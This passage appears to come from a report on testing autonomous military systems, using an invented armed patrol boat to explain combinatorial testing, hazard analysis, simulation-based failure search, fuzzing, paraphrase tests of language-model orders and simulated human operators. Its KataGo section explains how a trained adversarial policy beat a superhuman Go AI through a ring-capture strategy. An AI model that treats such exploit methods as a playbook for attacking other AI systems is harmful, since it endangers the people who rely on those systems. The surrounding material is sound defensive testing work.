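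These results support testing combinations of four to six settings where resources allow. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page last updated in 2024, recommends this but warns that it can't guarantee finding every defect. An older summary, NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive". The records may also over-represent simple failures, because only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough information to count the conditions, and investigators can presumably explain a failure with two causes more easily than one with seven.

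Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo themselves warn that the method may work less well for real-time software and for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events. The patrol boat's software fits both descriptions. Its 12 settings stay fixed during a run, but its 40 commands arrive one after another, and a covering array of the settings does not cover the order of the commands.

Testers can extend the idea to short sequences of commands. There are 1,600 ways to send two commands in a row, including the same command twice, and 4,800 if testers distinguish three lengths of pause. Running all 4,800 under each of 33 setups that together cover every pair of settings would take less than two days at one run a second. At the same rate, running every sequence of three commands, with the same choice of pauses, would take nearly a week under a single setup. These tests would still miss a fault that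 appears only after "resume patrol", a dropped link, a reconnection and then two more commands.

Learned components fit the method even less well. In ordinary code, a fault that needs two conditions often sits inside two nested "if" statements, and programmers rarely nest many. A neural network that labels pictures combines thousands of pixel values in every answer. A failure may depend on a slight change to all of them, so counting the conditions involved makes little sense. Richard and colleagues report that measures of combinatorial coverage for language models remain imperfect and hard to interpret.

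A learned component may also respond differently each time it receives the same input. If some combination makes the boat fail in one run out of ten, a single run will probably not show the failure. Testers need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Doing each of the 33 runs 29 times would bring the total to 957 runs.

### Measuring effects as well as finding faults

Testers use a covering array to look for combinations that fail. They often also want to know how much a condition changes performance, especially a person's, and for that they use design of experiments. They vary several factors together, following a plan that lets them separate the effect of each. Design of experiments belongs to a family of statistical methods that the Department of Defense guidebook recommends.

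Suppose the boat's testers measure how long operators take to answer an alert. In clear weather with five craft in view, the average is 6 seconds. Increasing the number of craft to thirty raises it to 9 seconds, and fog alone raises it to 8. Testers who changed only one factor at a time would add the two delays and expect about 11 seconds in fog with thirty craft. But when the boat's testers run that combination, they measure an average of 23 seconds. The extra 12 seconds come from an interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on the other, and they push the average past the 20-second response time that the operating envelope assumes.

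The order of the runs also matters. If every operator did the foggy runs last, practice would make fog seem less harmful than it is, or tiredness would make it seem worse. Testers avoid this by randomising the order. They also have each operator work under every condition, so that they can compare the same person's results across conditions.

### Finding inputs that nobody listed

All these methods start from a list of inputs, so the tests will miss any input the list omits. Hazard analysis starts from the harm instead. Nancy Leveson developed one widely used form, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Department of Defense guidebook includes STPA among its methods for planning tests.

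Analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent. For the patrol boat, one loss might be its gun killing a fishing crew, and another might be an attacker reaching the ships in the harbour. The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. The operator sends commands through the console to the boat's software, which controls the gun. She receives camera pictures, threat labels and the gun's status in return.

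Next, they take each command and look for circumstances in which it could lead to a loss. The command might be missing, wrong for the situation, given at the wrong time, or in force for too short or too long a time. Finally, they look for causes. When the controller is a person, the cause is often a mistaken belief about what the machine is doing. The table shows this analysis for "cease fire", which the operator expects to stay in force until she cancels it.

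| How the command fails | What happens | What the operator believes |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The boat aims at a fishing boat and she does nothing | The weapon is in warn-only mode, because the console still shows the mode from the previous watch |
| Given wrongly | She stops the boat from firing at a real attacker | The craft is the pilot launch that she was expecting |
| Too early | She sends the command before the gun fires, and the software discards it | The boat has accepted the order and will not fire |
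| Too late | She sends it after the first burst | The boat will sound another warning before it fires |
| Stopped too soon | She cancels it while a second fishing boat is still in the line of fire | The area is clear, because the camera picture froze several seconds ago |

A tester working through the list of 40 commands would never reach the "not given" case, because in that case the operator sends nothing. Analysts find it by asking why a sensible operator would send no command. Testers can then reproduce the cause by making the console show an old mode, and add "mode display out of date" to the covering array as a thirteenth factor. Engineers could also address the problem before any test by making the console flash whenever the weapon mode changes.

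An incomplete diagram makes the analysis incomplete. If the analysts leave out the harbour master, whose notices tell the operator which craft to expect, they may never ask what happens when a notice is wrong. STPA also doesn't estimate how likely each case is, so somebody has to decide which ones to test first.

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a related method that concentrates on what people and machines pass to each other. Analysts draw the activities of the person and the machine in separate lanes of a diagram and mark every exchange between them. They apply a general list of failure modes to each exchange, adapt those failures to the particular system, and trace their causes and effects through the diagram.

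Larwood and colleagues suggest two sets of questions about information that an AI system gives a person. The first set covers the person's intentions, since she may use the output as the designer meant, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it. The second covers the machine. For the boat's threat labels, analysts would ask how often the labels are right, whether the errors follow a pattern, such as always affecting wooden boats, and whether the same picture always gets the same label. They would also ask whether a tiny change to the picture can change the label, whether the operator can see how confident the software is, and how quickly the labels get worse in waves just above the two-metre limit.

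The worked example is an invented AI assistant that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. One failure is a recommendation that the controller can't understand in time. This can happen because small changes in the data keep altering the sequence, or because the data comes from the edge of the conditions the designers planned for. After several such failures, the controller may stop looking at the recommendations or start accepting them without understanding them.

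The same reasoning applies to the patrol boat. If a dinghy drifts back and forth across the 50-metre line, its label flickers between "clear" and "too close", and the operator learns to ignore it. Engineers can reduce the flicker with hysteresis, which means using a different threshold in each direction, for example starting the warning at 50 metres and stopping it only at 60. This adds another edge to test, and testers have to approach the 50-metre edge from farther out and the 60-metre edge from closer in.

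Larwood and colleagues don't claim that their questions are exhaustive, and they don't prescribe a fixed way to trace a failure. They also don't compare their method with others on a real system, so it is unknown whether it finds risks that STPA would miss. Using both methods on the boat seems reasonable, since the STPA table above starts from the operator's commands, while the two sets of questions start from what the machine shows her.

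### When testers disagree about the right response

Testers can find obvious failures by running every row of a covering array and looking for software crashes, much as automated fuzzing does with random inputs. This check would miss a boat that follows the wrong trawler, because its software can make that mistake without crashing.

Suppose an autonomous boat is ordered to "keep an eye on the trawlers north of the breakwater but stay clear of their nets", and one trawler turns south towards the harbour. An officer who thinks the order refers to those particular trawlers expects the boat to follow. Another thinks it refers to the area and expects the boat to stay there. A third wants the boat to ask for clarification. All three readings are reasonable, so the testers have no correct answer to test against until someone with authority chooses one.

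Rules of engagement, the orders that state when a military may use force, settle some cases. If they forbid firing without a warning, a run fails when the boat fires without one, whatever the typed order meant. But the rules often permit an action without requiring it, and terms such as "hostile intent" leave the decision to a person's judgment. The rules can also differ between allies. Richard and colleagues imagine a national system that joins a coalition network and brings its own rules of engagement and chain of authorisation, so a response that passes under one country's rules might fail under another's.

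Stated constraints are conditions that must hold in every run, however testers read the order. For example, the gun must not fire after "cease fire" has arrived, and the boat must stay 50 metres from any marked net. Programmers can write these conditions into the software as assertions, so that a computer can check thousands of runs without an officer. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei cite work on smart cards in which this approach found 80% to 90% of errors. The checks should cover the whole run, since a boat may cross the nets and still finish in the right place. A boat can also satisfy every prohibition while failing its task, for example by never leaving the harbour.

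Testers can also compare two runs without knowing the right answer. If reporting every five minutes and every ten minutes belong to the same class, the boat should avoid a ferry equally well under both. If it doesn't, either the boat has a fault or the two settings don't belong in the same class. NIST's *Our Research Program* reports that combinatorial methods can detect a significant number of faults without a conventional oracle. Comparing runs won't reveal a fault that affects both in the same way.

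For the remaining cases, testers can ask a panel of experienced officers to judge each run separately before they discuss it. High agreement can be misleading because some of it may be due to chance. Suppose two officers each approve 80 runs out of 100 and give the same verdict on 80 runs. If each had picked 80 runs to approve at random, they would still agree on about 68. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for chance agreement, divides the 12 extra agreements by the 32 that were possible. The result is 0.375, which is weak support for treating either officer as an oracle. Officers with the same training may also make the same mistake, and a panel that knows a run ended badly may judge the decision too harshly.

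Even a panel that agrees may lack the information it needs to judge. Richard and colleagues describe software that reorders a force's priorities during an operation. The software may be responding correctly to new intelligence or misinterpreting the commander's intent, and the new priorities can look identical in both cases. Reviewers need a record of the information the software used and each step it took.

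Language models can read such records far faster than officers, but the evidence for using them as judges is poor. In an expert-annotated benchmark that Richard and colleagues cite, no model judged well across all types of task. Other researchers found that verdicts changed when they reworded the marking instructions without changing the meaning. In another study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the false positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues conclude that model judges are better suited to exploring results and picking out runs for review than to certification.

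If the officers still disagree about the trawler, a majority vote would hide the fact that the order is ambiguous, which is useful to know because real operators will probably type orders like it. In such cases, the navy could have the boat ask the operator what she meant. But a dinghy at 30 knots covers about 300 metres in the 20 seconds she has to answer, so the testers also need a rule for what the boat should do while it waits.

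## Simulation that searches for inputs the system handles badly

Testers choose every run in a covering array before the first one starts, so they can't use what they learn from one run to choose the next. If the patrol boat nearly hit a ferry in run 12, they would do better to try similar situations straight away. Search methods automate this with a program that runs the boat's software in a simulated harbour, scores how close each run came to failure, and uses the scores to choose the next inputs, such as a trawler's turns or the timing of an operator's commands.

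### Alternating cheap and costly tests

The September 2025 Department of Defense guidebook recommends a cycle that combines many cheap, rough tests with a few expensive, accurate ones. Testers begin with one component, such as the boat's cameras and classifier, and run it through very large batches of rough simulations. They set aside the cases it obviously passes or fails, because repeating those in an accurate test would teach them little. They run the most informative of the remaining cases in accurate tests, such as live trials or simulations with real operators at the controls. If the two sets of results agree, testers add components or widen the conditions and start again. If they disagree, the rough simulation usually contains a wrong assumption or a flawed model, so testers fix it and rerun the batch.

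For the patrol boat, the navy might simulate a million approaches by small craft. The boat handles 970,000 easily, fails in 20,000 that no boat could handle, and comes close to failing or succeeding in the other 10,000. The navy stages 40 of these close calls at sea. The simulation predicted that the boat would fail in 12 of them, but it fails in 25. Recordings show that spray on the camera lens, which the simulation left out, hid the approaching craft. Engineers add spray to the simulation and rerun all million approaches, and many that had looked easy become close calls.

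One weakness of this cycle is that testers set aside the easy cases based on the low-fidelity simulation, their least accurate evidence. They could guard against this by also staging some easy cases drawn at random. If the boat passed all 59 cases in such a sample, testers could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the supposedly easy cases were failures. With 970,000 of these cases, that could still leave nearly 48,500 failures.

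Large batches also require software that can run faster than real time. According to the guidebook, some decision software works properly only at normal speed. At that speed, a million ten-minute approaches would take one machine 19 years, or a thousand machines about a week.

### Random and weighted sampling

The simplest way to generate a large batch of simulations is to draw the conditions at random. In domain randomisation, which developers also use to train machine-learning systems, a program varies the scene and the machine together. It might change the light, the weather and the speed of other craft, along with the noise in the boat's sensors and the limits of its motors. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends this method because it produces odd combinations that a person writing scenarios would overlook.

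Testers still have to choose the ranges. If they limit simulated trawlers to 12 knots, no number of runs will show how the boat handles one at 15 knots. The boat may also do well only because its developers trained it on the same randomised scenes. Because testers usually choose the ranges for variety, the share of runs that fail doesn't show how often the boat would fail in a real harbour.

To estimate that rate, testers can draw conditions as often as they expect them in service, but a rare failure then takes a very long time to appear. Importance sampling speeds this up. Testers deliberately draw dangerous conditions too often and correct for it afterwards. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review, describes how testers bias simulated encounters towards those likely to end in a near collision. The estimated failure rate is

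p̂ = (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × f(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where n is the number of runs and xᵢ stands for the conditions in run i. I(xᵢ) is 1 if the boat failed in that run and 0 if it didn't. The weight f(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) divides the probability of those conditions in service by the probability with which testers drew them.

In one harbour, a dinghy might approach from behind a trawler in 1 in 1,000 encounters. If the boat fails in a tenth of these hidden approaches and in no others, its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. Testers who made 10,000 random runs would expect one failure on average, but would have a 37% chance of seeing none.

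If testers make half of the 10,000 runs hidden approaches, they can expect about 500 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 500 × 0.002/10,000, which is again 1 in 10,000. The typical error is now about 4% of that rate. Random sampling would need about 5.3 million runs to be as precise.

This gain depends on testers guessing correctly which encounters are dangerous. If the boat also failed in one of the 5,000 ordinary encounters, that single failure would have a weight of almost 2 and triple the estimate. If ordinary encounters cause rare failures, 5,000 runs may well miss them, and the estimate will then look precise but be too low.

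The method also requires knowing how often each condition really occurs. If hidden approaches occur in 1 encounter out of 100, the boat's failure rate is ten times as high. A navy can observe how often fishing crews steer behind trawlers, but it has no comparable data on how often future attackers will do so.

### Looking for the edge of safe behaviour

Boundary search looks for conditions where a small change turns success into failure, whereas boundary-value testing starts from documented limits, such as the 50-metre minimum distance.

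The search is easy when only one condition varies. If the boat copes with a dinghy at 10 knots and fails at 40, testers try 25 knots next. If it passes, they try 32.5, and they keep halving the gap. Seven runs locate the speed at which the boat starts to fail to within a quarter of a knot, whereas trying every quarter-knot would take about 120. But halving assumes that there is only one speed at which the boat goes from passing to failing. If the boat also fails between 14 and 16 knots, because the dinghy then moves at the same speed as the waves, these seven runs will miss that failure.

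With many conditions, a typical search works like this:

1. The program runs a few hundred simulations scattered across all the conditions and scores each one, for example by how close the dinghy came.
2. It fits a statistical model to the scores, which can predict the result of a new run far faster than the simulator can produce it.
3. It picks the next runs where the predicted score changes most sharply or where the prediction is least certain.
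4. It adds the new results, refits the model and repeats until the computing time runs out.
5. It reports pairs of neighbouring cases in which the boat passed one and failed the other.

The Department of Defense guidebook recommends boundary search for choosing real-world tests. The tools it lists include the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, which Mullins and colleagues described in a 2017 article on testing autonomous uncrewed vehicles for the US fleet.

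Engineers learn little from a simulated collision in which another driver swerves so late that no self-driving car could escape. *Rapidly-exploring Random Trees-based Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) therefore steers the search towards the edge, where a car only just avoids a collision or could have avoided one with a minor change. The method in *Discovering Decision Manifolds to Assure Trusted Autonomous Systems* (2024) looks for pairs of slightly different paths for another vehicle, one safe and one ending in a collision. For the patrol boat, such a pair might show that the outcome depends on whether a trawler turns two seconds earlier or later.

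Results near the boundary between passing and failing can change from run to run. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) reran each candidate pair three times and kept it only if it behaved as a boundary at least twice. It then ran the remaining pairs ten more times to measure how reliably the difference appeared. A navy that stages such a pair at sea should also repeat the runs, because one pass and one failure could easily be chance.

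A boundary search can also spend all its time around the first boundary it finds. *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes a sampler that addresses this by alternating between random and local sampling. It draws scenes at random until one exceeds a set level of risk, then samples a small region around that scene and checks whether it has collected enough neighbours.

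### The most likely path to a failure

A search program with full control of the other craft can nearly always cause a collision, for example by having a ferry turn sharply into the boat being tested at the last moment. Such failures are usually too unlikely to matter. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that looks for the most likely way the system could fail.

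The simulation moves forward in short steps. At each step, the search program chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or another person's action, and a probability model assigns it a probability. The program searches for a run that ends in failure and has the largest possible product of these probabilities.

The program learns to do this by reinforcement learning: it tries many sequences and favours those that earn a high reward. After each step, it receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so likelier sequences earn more. If the run ends in failure, the program also receives a large bonus. Otherwise, it loses points according to how far the run was from failing, so even runs that don't end in failure help guide its search.

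Two simulated trawlers might each hit the patrol boat after six steps. The first behaves normally for four steps, each with a probability of 0.9, and swerves violently twice, each time with a probability of 0.001. The second makes six mild turns towards the boat, each with a probability of 0.2. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives about 0.00000066 for the first sequence and 0.000064 for the second, which is nearly 100 times as likely. Engineers should look at the second sequence first, even though the swerves in the first are more dramatic.

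Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The search varied what the pilots did when they were not following ACAS X's instructions, using a statistical model based on radar records of American airspace. A failure meant two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

The search found such near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. Random sampling with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters. In one case, the aircraft crossed in altitude after ACAS X had instructed one pilot to climb but before he reacted. He was then below the other aircraft and started climbing towards it. ACAS X reversed its instruction, but the pilot's delay left too little time.

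Some of the three-aircraft failures had a different cause. Aircraft with ACAS X coordinate in pairs to decide which should climb and which should descend. In rare cases, all three received conflicting messages and none moved out of the way. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

Lee and colleagues chose starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble and then searched each one for a failure, so the 18% is not a failure rate. In about six million simulated encounters run without such a search, a later prototype had a near collision in fewer than 2 of every 10,000. That is about a thousandth of the share in which the search had found failures.

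The method can also compare two systems by running them side by side and rewarding the search when only one fails. Lee and colleagues started from 2,700 encounters and found 10 that led to near collisions with ACAS X but not with TCAS, the older system. When they reversed the search, they found 22 that did so only with TCAS. ACAS X alerts pilots later, which spares them unnecessary warnings but can leave too little time when aircraft climb or descend quickly. A navy could use the same comparison to check whether a software update fails in situations the old version handled.

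### Invalid, repeated and badly timed commands

Fuzzing means sending a program inputs it was not designed to receive and watching what it does. The Department of Defense guidebook includes it in failure-path testing, which looks for sequences of events that end in an error. These sequences can involve wrong user actions, slow or broken links, or two requests that arrive at once. The system can pass by refusing a bad command, as long as it gives the user a clear message, records the event and continues safely.

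A fuzzer for the patrol boat would start from recordings of normal sessions and alter them. It might give a setting a fifth value when only four exist, cut a command off halfway, send "resume patrol" twice, or delay "cease fire" by three seconds. It could also send "hold position" and "follow this contact" from two consoles within a hundredth of a second of each other. After each run, a computer checks the stated constraints, such as whether the gun held fire after "cease fire". When a run fails, the fuzzer removes commands one at a time to find the shortest sequence that still causes the failure. Testers then repeat that sequence after every software change.

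Random changes rarely produce a long sequence of commands that has to be exactly right to cause a failure. A genetic algorithm improves the odds by building new sequences from the ones the system handled worst. It might start with 100 sequences and score each by how long the boat's gun takes to stop after "cease fire". It keeps the 20 with the longest times, joins the beginning of one to the end of another, changes a few commands or delays at random, and runs the new sequences.

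How much the genetic algorithm helps depends on the score. A fault that needs five particular commands in order has a 1 in 102,400,000 chance of appearing in a random five-command sequence. If the gun took slightly longer to stop each time one of the five commands was in its right place, a search could find the commands one position at a time, in at most 200 runs. If the score showed only whether the boat passed or failed, a sequence with four correct commands would score the same as one with none, and the genetic algorithm would do little better than chance. Most real faults probably fall between these extremes.

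Genetic searches also tend to produce near copies of the same failure. Quality-diversity search avoids this by keeping a varied collection of failures. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which needs no training and can test many kinds of agent.

### One order in many wordings

Fuzzing works on commands with a fixed format, but for a typed order testers also need to know whether the wording changes what the boat does. In a paraphrase test, they write the same order in many ways, run each version from the same starting point, and measure how much the boat's behavior varies. "Watch the trawlers north of the breakwater and keep off their nets" should produce the same patrol as the original order to keep an eye on them, and so should versions with a spelling mistake or naval slang.

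Software based on a language model may respond differently even to identical words, so testers have to repeat each version. They might write 20 versions of the trawler order and run each 10 times in a scene where one trawler turns south. In 100 of the 200 runs, the boat follows that trawler, and in the other 100 it stays north of the breakwater. This total is consistent with two very different faults:

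| | Two runs with the same wording disagree | Two runs with different wordings disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The boat follows in 5 of 10 runs of every version | 56% | 50% |
| The boat always follows under 10 versions and never under the other 10 | 0% | 53% |

In the first case, the boat's choice is erratic regardless of the wording. In the second, the boat responds consistently to each wording, but operators who believe they are giving the same order get different behaviour. Training operators to use standard phrases could help only in the second case.

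Testers also have to check that their versions of an order mean the same thing. They can show each version to officers who haven't seen the original and ask what they would expect the boat to do. If the officers agree but the boat's behaviour varies, the fault is in the boat. If the officers disagree, the order belongs in a separate ambiguity test, which checks whether the boat asks for clarification.

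A boat that ignored half of every sentence could still pass a paraphrase test, so testers should also include small wording changes that ought to alter its behaviour, such as replacing "stay clear of their nets" with "inspect their nets".

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava et al., 2024), an early military study, compared the written advice that five language models gave in simulated crises. Each model's answers varied far more than rewording the same advice would explain. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent.

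The models responded more consistently to a specific incident than to a general crisis. The researchers suspected this was because fewer responses to a specific incident made sense. If so, a narrow order such as "stay 200 metres from this trawler" should produce less variation than "keep an eye on the trawlers".

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and they gave advice in words instead of controlling a vehicle. Each model also ran at its default temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, so chance may explain some of the variation.

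### How a superhuman Go program lost to a weak player

A system that performs very well on average can still lose almost every time to an unusual strategy. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* with KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, but lost to human amateurs.

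The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any player. During training, it could also query KataGo's neural network for its evaluation of any position, but it couldn't see the network's internal values. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture. An operator who relied on a similar confidence score from the patrol boat would get no useful warning.

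Searching more positions before each move only partly protected KataGo. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, a search that would take over an hour on a powerful home computer.

One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Other players later used it against several other leading programs. Similarly, an enemy might need computers to find a weakness in an autonomous boat that an ordinary dinghy crew could then exploit.

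Defences worked against attacks their designers had already seen, but attackers trained later could still win. An earlier attacker had tricked KataGo into passing too soon. When Wang and colleagues added a rule against such passes, that attacker lost all 1,000 games, but a newly trained one found the ring strategy. KataGo's developers then began adding positions from the ring attack to its training. The ring attacker soon won hardly any games, but after further training it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo, which was using a moderate amount of search.

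Later networks had more than twice as much of this defensive training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that they were still exploitable. One new attacker won 91% of games against the strongest network from the end of 2023, using a different trick in which KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones. This trick worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The defences also increased the computing needed for an attack, so enough training might eventually make attacks impractical. But people had used KataGo heavily since 2019, and the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. The boat's testers can't assume that a long record of good performance rules out similar weaknesses.

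More recent evidence from robotics supports the same conclusion. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), a humanoid robot completed every run when there was no interference, but hostile inputs disrupted its mission in 30 of 40 runs.

Attackers who can run a copy of the boat's software can search for weaknesses just as its testers do. They might capture a boat or buy a commercial product that uses the same components. The navy should therefore give its testers at least as much access as such attackers would have, and add human red teams, who can try ideas that the simulator doesn't allow.

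### Failures that the simulator can't produce

A search can change only what the simulator represents. In the ACAS X tests, simulated pilots always obeyed instructions, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. The search therefore could not include a pilot who ignored an instruction, however common such pilots might be. The simulation also left out the earlier warnings that tell real pilots about nearby traffic, so some of the sudden manoeuvres the search found were even less likely than their calculated probabilities. A better search algorithm would not have corrected either error, because both came from the model of human behaviour.

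Search programs can also exploit mistakes in the simulator. If a simulated trawler can pass through the breakwater, a program rewarded for collisions may well send it through to cause one. Testers therefore need to replay the failures and discard those that couldn't happen in reality.

A search that finds no failure is hard to interpret because, as Lee and colleagues point out, either no failure was reachable from that starting position or the search missed it. Formal verification, which checks a mathematical model exhaustively, can prove that a failure is impossible. For large systems, however, analysts usually have to simplify the model or check only part of it, and the proof then covers only what they checked.

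Failure counts can also be misleading. If testers find 40 failures in one version of the boat's software and 10 in the next, the software may have improved, or the second search may have had less computing time. Even with equal computing time, the 40 failures could all be variations on one fault that almost never matters, while the 10 include one that fishing crews would trigger every week.

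## Simulated operators, civilians and adversaries, and how well they match real people

The simulated pilots in the ACAS X tests were simple models of people that obeyed every instruction after a fixed delay. If testers replace the patrol boat's operator with a model of a person, they can run a million alerts without taking up anyone's time to respond to them. But the results then depend on how closely the model behaves like a real operator. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its guidebook that its models of people teaming with autonomous systems "are not yet comprehensive or mature".

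### Five kinds of human model

The table shows what developers need to build each kind of simulated operator, and how each might respond if the boat reports an approaching dinghy.

| Kind | What developers need | What the simulated operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Script | The operating procedure | Sends "follow this contact" after exactly 8 seconds, every time |
| Response-time and error distributions | Measurements from real operators | Answers after a random delay, usually near 8 seconds, and picks the wrong contact once in 200 answers |
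| Cognitive architecture | A theory of memory and attention, the procedure written as rules, and experiments to set the theory's constants | Looks at the map, tries to recall the weapon mode, and sometimes fails |
| Model trained on recordings | Many hours of console sessions | Does what operators usually did in similar situations |
| Language model | A written description of the operator and her task | Types "what's that dinghy up to? stay between it and the ferry" |

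Scripts work well when testers want to produce a specific behaviour, such as an operator who never answers, but they can't produce behaviour their author didn't think of.

Random delays make a simulated operator's response times more varied, but the simplest version treats each delay as independent of the others. If 3% of answers take longer than 20 seconds, the simulated operator will answer both alerts late in about 1 in 1,100 consecutive pairs. A real operator who has left the console will miss both, so the true figure could be close to 3 in 100. Developers can reduce this error by adding states that last several minutes, such as "away from the console".

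Cognitive architectures try to reproduce the mental steps that lead to an answer. ACT-R, which John Anderson and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, includes a theory of forgetting. Each memory has an activation B, which rises whenever the person uses the memory and fades afterwards. In simplified form, the chance p of recalling it is

p = 1/(1 + e^((τ − B)/s)), where B = ln Σ tⱼ^(−0.5)

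Here tⱼ is the number of seconds since the jth use, τ is a threshold and s is the amount of random noise. Suppose the operator checked the weapon mode once, and analysts have set τ to −3 and s to 0.5. She has an 87% chance of remembering the mode a minute later and a 5% chance after two hours. When she forgets, she has to look again or guess, so she can form wrong beliefs about the weapon that nobody scripted. But analysts have to estimate τ and s from experiments with people, and values measured in a quiet laboratory may not hold for operators on a night watch.

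Soar, another cognitive architecture, is built around choosing between actions. Some rules propose actions and others rank them. If the ranking ends in a tie, perhaps because headquarters and the local commander have sent conflicting orders, the program treats breaking the tie as a new problem and works on that first. In the 1990s, Soar programs flew simulated combat aircraft in American military exercises.

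Models trained on recordings often use behaviour cloning, in which software learns to predict a person's next action from the situation. This method requires no theory of memory, but it is unreliable in situations missing from the recordings. Recordings are also scarce for a new kind of machine. The guidebook points out that developers of autonomous systems have no established operators or past battles to learn from.

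The same methods can represent people outside the navy. For example, developers could train simulated fishing crews on recorded ship tracks. But those tracks show how crews steer around ordinary traffic, and crews may steer differently around an armed boat with nobody on board.

Adversaries are harder to model because they adapt and there are even fewer recordings of them. The search programs described earlier are better than models of human behavior at finding the worst an attacker could do. A human model can still help by restricting the search to what a dinghy crew could see, know and carry out.

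### Unfamiliar partners in a cooperative game

Much of the experimental evidence on simulated partners comes from Overcooked, a video game in which players run a kitchen together. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified two-player version. The players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Both receive the same points, so a player who blocks a corridor can lower the score for both.

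Many successful game-playing programs learned by playing against copies of themselves. Carroll and colleagues argued that this works in competitive games because an opponent's mistake can only help the program, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistake hurts both players. In one of their examples, an agent chooses a path that earns 8 points if its partner plays perfectly but only 1 point if the partner doesn't.

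To test this, they recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens and got about 16 usable games from most kitchens. They split the games in half and trained a model to imitate the players in each half. They used the first model as a training partner for an agent, and the second only as a stand-in for people in the tests. Agents that had trained with copies of themselves, or with a population of similar agents, did very well with each other but much worse with the stand-in. The agent that had trained with the first model did far better with the stand-in than they did.

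The researchers then recruited 60 people online, and each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model scored significantly higher overall than either of the others. It was ahead in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of the other agents in the remaining two. The advantage was smaller than in the simulation, and the researchers suspected this was because people could adapt and the human model couldn't. For example, some agents would only walk clockwise around the kitchen, and people learned to get out of their way.

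So the human model predicted the right winner but exaggerated the margin. In a less encouraging test, a planning program chose its moves by using one of the two human models to predict its partner, and it got stuck in loops when its partner was actually the other model. Both models came from the same pool of players, so even small differences between a human model and its subject can matter a great deal.

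In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) used varied simulated partners instead of realistic ones. They trained 32 agents separately, each with copies of itself, and saved three versions of each: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. A new agent then learned to work with all 96. In a study with 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games, the new agent delivered significantly more soup than agents trained by the other methods, including one that had trained with a human model. The participants also preferred it as a partner.

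The agent did much worse when its training left out unskilled partners. With a cloned human, it averaged 10.6 deliveries, while a version trained only with fully trained partners averaged 4.7. With untrained partners, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. Similarly, developers who test the patrol boat only with simulated experts may learn little about how it copes with a beginner.

Simulated partners who vary in skill and habits can still all want the same thing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example in a kitchen where onion soup is the faster way to score. Every partner in the pool learns to make onion soup, so an agent trained with them spoils the plan of a person who prefers tomatoes. Similarly, a pool of simulated operators who all try to complete the patrol quickly would leave out an operator who mainly wants to avoid annoying the fishermen.

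A good average score can also hide a serious weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) therefore borrows unit tests from software engineering. Designers look for unusual partner behavior and unusual situations the agent might meet, then write a test of whether the agent responds reasonably to each. The paper presents a set of these tests for Overcooked and uses it to compare three proposals for making agents more robust.

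For the patrol boat, separate unit tests might simulate an operator who approves every alert within half a second, one who alternates "hold position" and "resume patrol", and one who stops responding halfway through an engagement. The tester only has to decide that such an operator is possible, even if not typical, and what the boat should do.

Later experiments varied the environment as well as the partner. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) criticise the field for nearly always testing agents in the kitchens where they trained. When they moved such agents to 100 new kitchens, the agents failed. Their method varied both kitchens and partners during training. In two kitchens, 73 people scored higher with the resulting agent than with any of five rivals, even though four of the rivals had trained in those kitchens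 and it had not. In a simpler foraging task, an agent trained in varied places but only with copies of itself scored about half as much when both the partner and the place were new. Testing many simulated operators in one harbour, and one operator in many harbours, could therefore miss failures that occur only when both the operator and the harbour are new.

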